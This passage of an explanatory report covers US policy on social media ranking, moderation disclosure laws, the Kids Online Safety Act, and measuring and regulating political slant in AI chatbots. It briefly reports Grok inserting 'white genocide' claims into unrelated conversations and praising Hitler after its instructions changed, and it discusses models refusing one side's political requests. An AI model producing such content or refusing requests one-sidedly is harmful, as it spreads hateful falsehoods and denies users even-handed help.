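In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. This opened a second way to challenge the program, because a simple majority in each chamber could vote to overturn the rule. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, brought a resolution to do so, but on July 16 the Senate refused to take it up, 46 to 50 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes a vote along party lines.

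The committee and the Senate have different members, but the form of the two measures probably mattered too. House Republicans could support the funding ban as one item in a large spending bill that their party had written. To support Wyden's resolution, Republican senators had to single out a Trump administration program and reject it on a Democrat's motion.

The spending bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap law that left WISeR running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. Congress could pass a funding ban before or after that date, but the president would have to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

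## Social media feeds and content moderation, 2018 to 2026

When a social media platform ranks a post so low that nobody sees it, the author usually isn't told and may conclude that nobody was interested. Conservatives have long suspected platforms of burying or deleting their posts, while progressives accuse them of promoting hatred and falsehoods because these keep people scrolling. Both Republican and Democratic states responded with laws that make platforms disclose more. Congress has spent almost five years on a bill to protect children online. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it is still not law.

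### How a feed ranks posts

People who use Facebook or X (formerly Twitter) have far more posts available to them than they could read. To choose among them, the platform uses a model that predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n.$$

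Here $p_1$ is the predicted probability of the first kind of reaction, $w_1$ is its weight, and so on. Posts with the highest scores generally appear first.

In 2023 Twitter published the weights it gave to reactions when ranking posts, which platforms rarely do. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 13.5 and a report to the moderators for −369. Suppose the model has to rank a photo of a garden and an insult aimed at a politician, and only these four reactions matter.

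| | Garden photo | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a repost | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a reply counts for 13.5 | 0.195 | 0.435 |
| Score if a reply counts for 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The insult ranks first under Twitter's weights because people are three times as likely to reply to it as to the garden post. If engineers cut the reply weight below 1.5, the garden post would rank first. Reports could also reverse the order without a change in the weights. If the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone would report the insult, its score would fall by 0.369, to 0.066, well below the garden post's. Any of these rankings can occur without anyone at the company having an opinion about the politician.

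Engagement, the total of reactions such as replies, is a proxy target. A platform can count replies, but it can't easily measure whether people are glad they read a post, and a reply may express gratitude or fury. The platform also never learns how people would have reacted to the posts it didn't show them.

After a 2018 redesign to encourage "meaningful social interactions," Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including an angry face, as five likes when ranking posts. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company's data scientists had found posts with many angry reactions disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

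### What audits and experiments found

One way to test the proxy is to ask users what they think of the posts it selects. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about posts the algorithm chose for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 38%. Readers said the algorithm's political choices made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the others. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, hostile posts became less common, but users may also have seen more posts they already agreed with. A regulator who required platforms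 to rank by satisfaction instead of engagement might therefore reduce complaints about hostility but prompt complaints about one-sided feeds.

The best evidence on partisan amplification came from inside Twitter, which had kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed since 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used this group as a baseline to measure how much the algorithm increased the reach of politicians' posts. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, with Germany the exception. In Canada the increase was 167% for Conservative politicians and 43% for Liberal politicians. The researchers could not explain the difference, which may have come from how users reacted to the posts rather than from any political preference at the company.

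Whether feeds change people's opinions is harder to establish. In a study of more than 40,000 people, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Newer experiments did find changes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of about 1,250 people for 10 days during the 2024 campaign. An AI model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up for some people and down for others. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that people's dislike of the other party rose when these posts moved up and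 fell when they moved down. The change was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* also reports its own controlled experiment, in which personalized rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more extreme content.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative algorithms at once on Facebook, X and Reddit. Researchers assigned one-seventh of the participants to each algorithm and two-sevenths to an unchanged feed. They found that polarization could fall slightly without a loss of engagement. The sample has some weaknesses, because only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer could join, and only 9,386 of the 17,095 who installed the study's browser extension kept it for a week.

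*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain why the Facebook experiment found no effect. The researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved toward conservative positions on several issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after they turned it off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss the algorithm's earlier effects.

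### Opposite complaints about a hidden system

These studies are limited evidence against the claim that platforms suppress conservatives, because conservatives complained mostly about moderation, the removal of posts and accounts, which most of the studies did not measure. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. In January 2021 the major platforms suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol. A platform's algorithm can spread conservative politicians' posts widely while its moderators remove more conservative accounts than liberal ones.

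Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election and found that those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to unreliable news sites, even when politically balanced panels of ordinary people judged which sites were unreliable, so a rule against misinformation would have produced unequal suspensions even if it had been enforced neutrally.

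The finding shows that unequal suspensions alone cannot establish whether Twitter was biased, much as unequal error rates could not settle the dispute over COMPAS. It does not prove that Twitter was neutral. Some conservatives compare how often platforms suspend each party's supporters, while the platforms' defenders compare how they treat people who broke the same rule. A similar argument has since begun over chatbots.

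Progressives worried more about what platforms left up and promoted. They cited internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released in 2021, and the murder of 10 Black people in Buffalo in 2022 by a gunman who had absorbed racist ideas online. Conservatives and progressives both objected that outsiders could not see how the system worked, but they cited little of the same evidence, and conservatives thought the system removed too much while progressives thought it removed too little. A complete log of a platform's decisions would have interested both sides, though conservatives would have searched it for posts wrongly removed and progressives for posts wrongly left up.

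The platforms defend moderation as editorial judgment, like a newspaper choosing which letters to print. They say users would leave a service full of spam and abuse. Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, argued in 2021 that users shape their own feeds by what they follow and click, and that the company gains nothing from hateful posts because advertisers do not want to appear beside them. Companies also warn that spammers would exploit detailed information about their systems. X left out the weights when it published code for a newer ranking system in January 2026.

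### Disclosure laws in red and blue states

Florida and Texas passed their laws in 2021, within months of Trump's suspension. California followed in 2022 with Assembly Bill 587, and New York in 2024 with the Stop Hiding Hate Act. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) covers most of these laws' provisions and the related court cases. The Texas Tribune (2024) describes the reports and appeals process that the Texas law requires.

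| Requirement | Florida | Texas | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules for posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on moderation twice a year | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report separately on categories such as hate speech and disinformation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explain each removal to the user | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Obey limits on what the platform may remove | Yes | Yes | No | No |

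The Florida, Texas, California and New York laws share the first requirement, and a legislator from either party could have voted for that part of any of them. The Texas, California and New York laws also call for regular figures on enforcement. The remaining provisions show that legislators hoped for different results. Florida and Texas wanted platforms to explain removals so that users could contest them, which would probably lead platforms to remove less. California and New York legislators wanted companies to state publicly whether they had a policy on hate speech and how often they enforced it, which might shame them into removing more.

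All four states also let their attorneys general enforce at least part of the law, and each attorney general belonged to the party that had written it. So a Texas conservative who liked mandatory reports in Texas had reason to distrust a California official who collected reports on "disinformation."

### Which disclosures survived in court

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to compelled speech, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling purpose and has used the least restrictive means. Few laws pass this test. Businesses get less protection when the state only requires them to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, such a rule need only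 be reasonably connected to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

A federal appeals court applied this test to Florida's law in 2022. It allowed the requirement to publish moderation standards, because customers have an interest in knowing the terms of the service, but blocked the requirement to justify each removal. Platforms remove millions of posts a day, and Florida allowed damages of up to $100,000 per claim, so 10,000 inadequate explanations could have cost a company $1 billion. Another appeals court upheld the Texas law in full in September 2022.

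In *Moody v. NetChoice*, in July 2024, the Supreme Court threw out both decisions because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. The Texas Tribune reports that the justices wondered about services such as Etsy, Uber and Gmail. The justices also held that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which views to carry, which made the restrictions on moderation unlikely to survive. The Court had agreed to review only the moderation limits and the individual explanations, so its ruling did not affect the general duty to publish rules. A year later, in a revised complaint in a Texas trial court, the trade group CCIA (2025) still argued that the Texas law had enough unconstitutional uses to be struck down entirely.

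California's law failed on a different point. A trial judge accepted it in 2023 as ordinary consumer disclosure, but in 2024 an appeals court, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, objected to the required reports on particular categories of speech. The court reasoned that whether a post counts as hate speech is a matter of opinion, so a company that has to say how it defines the term, or that it has no definition, must take a position in a political argument. It said the state could have asked whether a company moderates certain kinds of speech without making it define them publicly. In March 2025 the trial court permanently blocked the category reports with both parties' consent, but the duty to publish terms of service survived.

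New York has fared better so far. Its first attempt, a 2022 law passed after the Buffalo murders, required platforms to publish a policy on "hateful conduct" and take complaints about it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a blog, sued. A federal appeals court concluded in 2025 that the law would be valid if platforms could describe their policies in their own words, but not if they had to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. New York's highest court ruled in June 2026 that platforms did not have to refer to that definition.

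X also challenged New York's newer Stop Hiding Hate Act, which is much closer to California's law. A federal trial judge dismissed the suit on August 26, 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026) quotes his view that companies need only "speak truthfully about their offerings." He accepted roughly what an appeals court in California had rejected, so the category reports are much less legally secure than the duty to publish rules, which courts in several parts of the country have upheld.

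Courts have made the same distinction in other cases that the Congressional Research Service describes. California wanted online businesses to report whether their products could expose children to harmful content, and an appeals court objected that this made them give opinions about speech. Courts also blocked health warnings that Texas required on pornography sites and Colorado required on social media, partly because experts disagree about the science. Even a requirement to disclose facts can be blocked. A judge stopped an Arkansas rule that platforms give parents a dashboard of their children's habits, because platforms would first have had to collect every visitor's age. In March 2026, however, a judge refused to block a California law that makes AI developers disclose information about their training data. That case is on appeal.

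The disclosure requirements that most easily survive court challenges reveal little about how platforms rank posts. A user can read a platform's rules and still not know why a post reached nobody. Texas also requires platforms to describe how they rank content, but a general description would not let anyone redo the calculation that ranked an insulting post above one about a garden.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

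The two parties agreed on far more when the users were children. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in the Senate in February 2022, after hearings on Haugen's documents. Both criticized platforms for designing their products to maximize the time children spent on them. They relied on the same documents and testimony from parents whose children had died. They also agreed on a remedy, a *duty of care*, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms listed in the bill.

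The first version of the Kids Online Safety Act required platforms to act in minors' "best interests" and let every state attorney general enforce that duty, so someone would have to decide what had harmed a child. More than 90 civil rights and LGBTQ groups warned in 2022 that a conservative official could call information about being gay or transgender a danger to mental health. Their concern grew in 2023, when a video showed Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the bill, naming the protection of children from transgender influence as a conservative priority shortly before she discussed the bill. Her staff said the two subjects were separate.

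Blumenthal and Blackburn rewrote the bill in February 2024. They took enforcement of the duty away from the states and left it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. They also tied the duty to design features such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds, so that platforms would be responsible for how they kept teenagers watching, not for what each video was about. Several large LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition.

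The change may also help the bill in court. An appeals court upheld a California rule that children's accounts be private by default, because the rule applied regardless of what the children said. The same court blocked a limit on showing children a post's like count, because the count conveys a message. Another judge suggested that a ban on endless scrolling might be valid because users could still reach all the same posts by clicking a button.

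On July 30, 2024, the Senate passed the bill 91 to 3. The three opponents were Ron Wyden, a liberal Democrat, and two of the most libertarian Republicans, Rand Paul and Mike Lee. Wyden feared that a future Republican administration would use the law against gay and transgender people and information about abortion. Paul had a similar concern about pro-life messages, asking whether platforms would hide them because they might distress teenage mothers. He also asked whether platforms would hide climate news because it makes young people anxious. House Republican leaders, whose party had spent years accusing Democratic officials of censorship, never brought the Senate's bill to a vote.

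The sponsors revised the duty again that December, with help from X, and reintroduced the bill in 2025. The new text covered depression and anxiety only if they were clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use. It also barred the government from enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints. The Washington Times (2026) reports that House Republicans rewrote the bill at least three times in two years and that Democrats opposed each version because it lacked the duty of care.

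| Version | Duty on platforms | Harms to minors | Who enforces the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 2022 | Act in minors' best interests | A broad list, including self-harm and eating disorders | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Senate, February 2024 | Take reasonable care in design features | A list that includes anxiety, depression and eating disorders | FTC |
| Senate, 2025 | Take reasonable care in design features | Anxiety and depression only if diagnosable and related to compulsive use | FTC, but not on the basis of viewpoint |
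| House, June 2026 | Have "reasonable policies" | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive practices | Federal and state officials |

The House's list gives officials much less to interpret, since most of the conduct on it is already illegal. It also omits eating disorders, depression and compulsive use, the harms that had brought many parents to Congress. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the tech industry seemed to prefer the House's approach, partly because companies have more experience with a "reasonable" standard. NetChoice, the trade group that fought the Florida and Texas laws, said both bills would still fail under the First Amendment because they treat legal speech as harmful.

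The House passed its version, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026, narrowly clearing the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast procedure. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that Republicans won over Frank Pallone, the leading Democrat on the committee, by letting states impose their own duty of care. Their earlier text would have overridden stricter state laws. The compromise over state power produced a majority in the House but did not satisfy the Senate. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, thought the bill would help companies get lawsuits dismissed, including cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California.

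Free speech groups also objected to the House bill. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said it would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet as we know it." The EFF said that to know which users are minors, a platform may have to check everyone's age with identity documents or face scans, even though the bill does not explicitly require this.

On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, including its duty of care, by voice vote. The bill has the support of 75 senators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Blackburn called the House's version "toothless" and said the Senate "cannot and will not accept" it, according to K-12 Dive. By this time Trump's appointees ran the FTC, and it was now Democrats who feared federal enforcement. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee,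 warned in *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that the bill "could be weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people," and said the Trump FTC's treatment of transgender children made the danger greater. Moving enforcement from the states to Washington had reassured liberals while a Democrat was president. The 2025 text bans enforcement based on viewpoint, which offers some protection whoever is in office, but the FTC would still decide first whether a case was really about design.

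Congress has shown that it can regulate platforms when a law defines the harm narrowly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which passed the House 409 to 2, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent when the subject asks. An official enforcing it has to decide whether an image is intimate and whether the subject consented, which is much easier than deciding whether a feed contributed to a teenager's depression.

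By early December 2026 the full Senate had not voted on either children's bill. Both will lapse on January 3 unless the two chambers agree on a text first.

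## Political slant and discrimination in AI models, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot generates its own answers instead of ranking what other people have written, as a social media feed does, so a company can't blame another user for its chatbot's slanted answer. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, conservatives complained that it leaned left. Progressives have since made similar complaints about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI, but repealed it two years later, before it took effect.

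### Where a chatbot's politics come from

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and it picks up common opinions along with grammar. Developers then train it to answer questions helpfully, often with human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, $r$, that reproduces their choices. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

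$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B on a question about gun control. A's score, $r_A$, must then exceed B's score, $r_B$, by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. The developers adjust the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty, $\beta$, for drifting from its earlier behavior. Ideally, this multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. If the chatbot used to give both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. The chatbot then gives answer A 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it and nobody at the company chose a side. Actual training only approximates this ideal, and a larger penalty would weaken the effect.

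Companies also write guidelines and train their models to follow them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company rewards its chatbot, Claude, for answers that match a list of traits. One trait is answering so that no one could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

The last influence is the *system prompt*, instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users usually don't see. A company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Anthropic found that the system prompt can substantially change political answers. Businesses that build products on Claude can write different instructions, so the same model can answer political questions differently in two apps.

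Any of these influences could produce the same slanted answer, so an outsider can't easily tell which one caused it. Some companies publish their guidelines and system prompts, but they rarely release the ratings or the original training text. Researchers compared models before and after the later stages of training and found that these stages generally increase a liberal lean. This suggests that ratings, guidelines or both contribute to the lean, but it doesn't show how much each does. Chatbots' wording is also partly random, so a screenshot of one answer is weak evidence of how a model usually responds.

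### Three ways to measure slant

The simplest way to test a model for political slant is to give it a political questionnaire written for people. Brookings describes an early example from January 2023, in which researchers at the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere found that ChatGPT leaned left. Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions about itself. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticizes them for covering only a small part of everyday use.

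A newer audit, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this criticism. It found that closed models, which only their developers can inspect, scored as much more culturally progressive than models that anyone can download. But when the models classified news articles, they often labeled neutral ones as left-leaning, whereas a progressive person judging the news from their own position would tend to label neutral articles as right-leaning. The models also recognized 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model's score on a questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle other political tasks, and Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that a single left-right scale is not enough.

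A second method is to ask readers to judge the slant of models' answers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers on 30 political topics from 24 models made by eight companies, then showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the participants made 180,126 evaluations, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

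Evidence that both parties accept has been rare in disputes over algorithms. But these ratings measure perceptions, and a reader may see a correct answer as slanted. The researchers think this had little effect on their results, because most of their topics involved conflicts of values that facts could not resolve. They still advise companies and policymakers to use other measures as well.

The third method compares a model's answers to opposite requests. A tester might ask for an essay defending Republican health policy and another defending Democratic health policy, and check whether they are equally good. Anthropic did this in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair counted as even-handed if the two answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

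| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic considers the first four scores too close to rank. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the others with one, which may have affected the results. The differences were larger on another measure. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

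OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier. It wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. It scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

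OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. The total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If 1% of answers concern politics, up to 1% of those political answers could be slanted. At a rate of 0.01% of all answers, a service that gives a billion answers a day could produce up to 100,000 slanted ones.

Both companies used AI models to grade the answers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but two models trained on similar text could share a slant. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only noted that the issue was complex, while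 Claude failed the pair because that answer did not do what the user had asked.

The tests also had commercial uses. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI." Still, Anthropic did not rank its own models first. Its results partly match the readers' ratings, since Google's models did well in both and OpenAI's did worse.

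### The baseline decides the verdict

All three methods compare a model with a *baseline*, a standard of correct or neutral behavior. Two testers with the same data can reach opposite conclusions if they choose different baselines.

Suppose a model reviews a list of political claims and affirms 100 of them. Of these, 60 are left-coded, meaning that progressives make them more often, and 40 are right-coded. If $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of left-coded and right-coded claims affirmed, and $b$ is the left-coded share that the tester considers correct, the slant is

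$$s = \frac{L}{L+R} - b.$$

A tester who expects an even split sets $b$ at 0.5 and finds that the model leans left by 10 percentage points. Another tester has a panel of experts review the same list, and the experts affirm 70 left-coded claims and 30 right-coded ones. With $b$ at 0.7, the same model leans right by 10 points. A longer test wouldn't settle which way the model leans. If the model affirmed 600 left-coded claims and 400 right-coded ones, chance couldn't explain either gap, and each tester would be more confident in their own result.

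Each baseline has a weakness. An even split makes sense only if the list contains equally sound claims from each side, so whoever writes the list can change the result by adding a few bad claims that one side likes. With an expert panel, people would argue about which experts to choose, and conservatives who think universities lean left have little reason to accept the panel's verdict. Public opinion could serve as a third baseline, but a model would then score well for repeating popular mistakes.

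Paired prompts test only whether a model gives equal help with opposite requests, so evaluators don't have to decide which claims are true. This suits requests for persuasive essays. It works less well when the evidence strongly favors one side, because two equally impressive essays would mislead readers about the evidence.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no choice of baseline can be neutral. A moderate position is still a position, and refusing to take any position favors whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself endorses values such as tolerance. Neutrality is also hard to check, because nobody can fully predict an answer's consequences or know its author's intentions. Slanted training text and slanted raters may add technical obstacles.

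These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but some models are still more slanted than others. A chatbot that writes campaign speeches for one party and refuses to write them for the other is less neutral by any baseline than a chatbot that writes them for both. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality is a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate neutrality.

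| Approximation | What the developer does | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Has the model decline the question | Users may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | Has it give related facts instead of an answer | The choice of facts can suggest an opinion |
| Reasonable pluralism | Has it present every reasonable view | Someone has to decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labels biased answers | The bias remains |
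| Uniform neutrality | Gives similar answers to all users | Users have less control |
| Reflective neutrality | Matches the model to the user's own views | People hear what they already believe |
| System transparency | Describes the whole model's bias | The bias remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Relies on a market of differing models | Any one model may be slanted |

Several of these conflict. A developer can't give everyone similar answers and also match each user's views. Refusing some questions can make individual answers safer, but it can also slant the model as a whole if the model refuses one side's questions more often.

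Uniform neutrality is the easiest kind to write into a test that both parties would accept. A tester could ask a model the same question twice, once with signs that the user is a liberal and once with signs that the user is a conservative, and compare the answers without anyone having to agree on the right one. This test could detect pandering but miss a consistent slant, because a model that gave every user the Republican platform would pass. To detect a consistent slant, testers still need a baseline.

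### Opposite complaints about chatbots

Conservatives complain that a few companies in a liberal industry have built their politics into products that millions of people consult. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, objecting that chatbots asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism had put Trump last. The ranking question invited a political judgment, and any order could have offended one party or the other.

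The left's best example is Grok. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and then started publishing its prompts. In July, after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. The company apologized and said outdated instructions had made Grok imitate the tone of other users.

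Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test four months later. The score neither excuses the posts nor is discredited by them, because the two involved different instructions and tasks. A test result describes a model under one set of instructions and can go out of date as soon as the company changes them.

Progressives also object to government pressure on what models say. Edward Markey, the Massachusetts senator who warned about the Trump FTC, urged AI companies in 2025 to resist the president's order on woke AI. Republicans had made much the same complaint when Biden administration officials pressed social media companies to remove posts. Hall warns in *AI's Political Architecture* that the order doesn't define ideological bias or explain how to avoid sliding into censorship, but also that without better tools, technology executives are left to decide the models' politics themselves.

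Both sides object that AI models are opaque and that owners can change a model's politics unnoticed. They share some evidence, since Democrats also saw most models as left-leaning, but each side prefers to cite different scandals. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that politicians of both parties have called for transparency and proof that models are unbiased. They disagree about who should judge that proof. In August 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen and its allies asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it failed the president's own standards. The next month, the administration agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents per agency.

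### From the "woke AI" order to a contract clause

Trump signed the order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," on July 23, 2025, six months after revoking President Biden's AI order. It covers only models that federal agencies buy. The first of its two principles, *truth-seeking*, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, forbids models to manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

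The two principles can conflict. In the example above, truth-seeking requires matching the expert baseline, while neutrality, if it means balance, requires an even split. If developers retrained the model to affirm 70 left-coded claims instead of 60, it would match the expert baseline but be twice as far from an even split. The order limits the conflict by forbidding only partisan judgments that developers "intentionally encode" and that the user neither requested nor can readily see. So a slant that came from a 60% majority of raters might be allowed, and a purchasing officer would have trouble proving intent anyway.

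Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, is the budget office's guidance on applying the order. It restates the neutrality principle without the DEI example. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests such as paired prompts, and any changes made to comply with the laws of a state or a foreign government. They should avoid demanding the model's numerical settings. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

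The guidance therefore asks vendors for documents and leaves the definition of bias mostly to them. Hickok (2026) criticized it in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, tried to write a stricter contract clause and revised it twice. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause.

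| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | October 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the two principles | Ensure it | Make "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers |
| Language on ideology | Bans dogma, with DEI as an example | Bans dogma, with no example | Mostly gone |
| Bias tests by the government | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
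| Contractor's costs after termination | No cap | A cap set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

Companies wanted these changes. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that raised concerns about the June draft, and Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the main complaints. Companies can't easily promise to "ensure" neutrality when there is no agreed way to measure it. The June draft did add some protection for companies, since the government would have had to give written notice of a violation, share the basis for its finding, and allow time for a fix before ending the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

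GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on October 19. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says it applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot or a product in which one is an important feature, and the model handles government data. Contractors have seven days to report any significant change that makes answers more biased or less truthful. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and still plans a formal rule.

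The word "ideology" has mostly disappeared from the contractor's duties, but the government keeps its discretion. It may test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government," and may suspend the model's use at any time. Trump's appointees choose the tests today, but a Democratic administration could use the same wording to test Grok against a different baseline.

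In an October 20 memo, the Pentagon told its buyers that they must follow the White House directives and gave them its own sample contract language, which they can adapt to each purchase, according to Harper. Two agencies may therefore hold the same model to different standards.

### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

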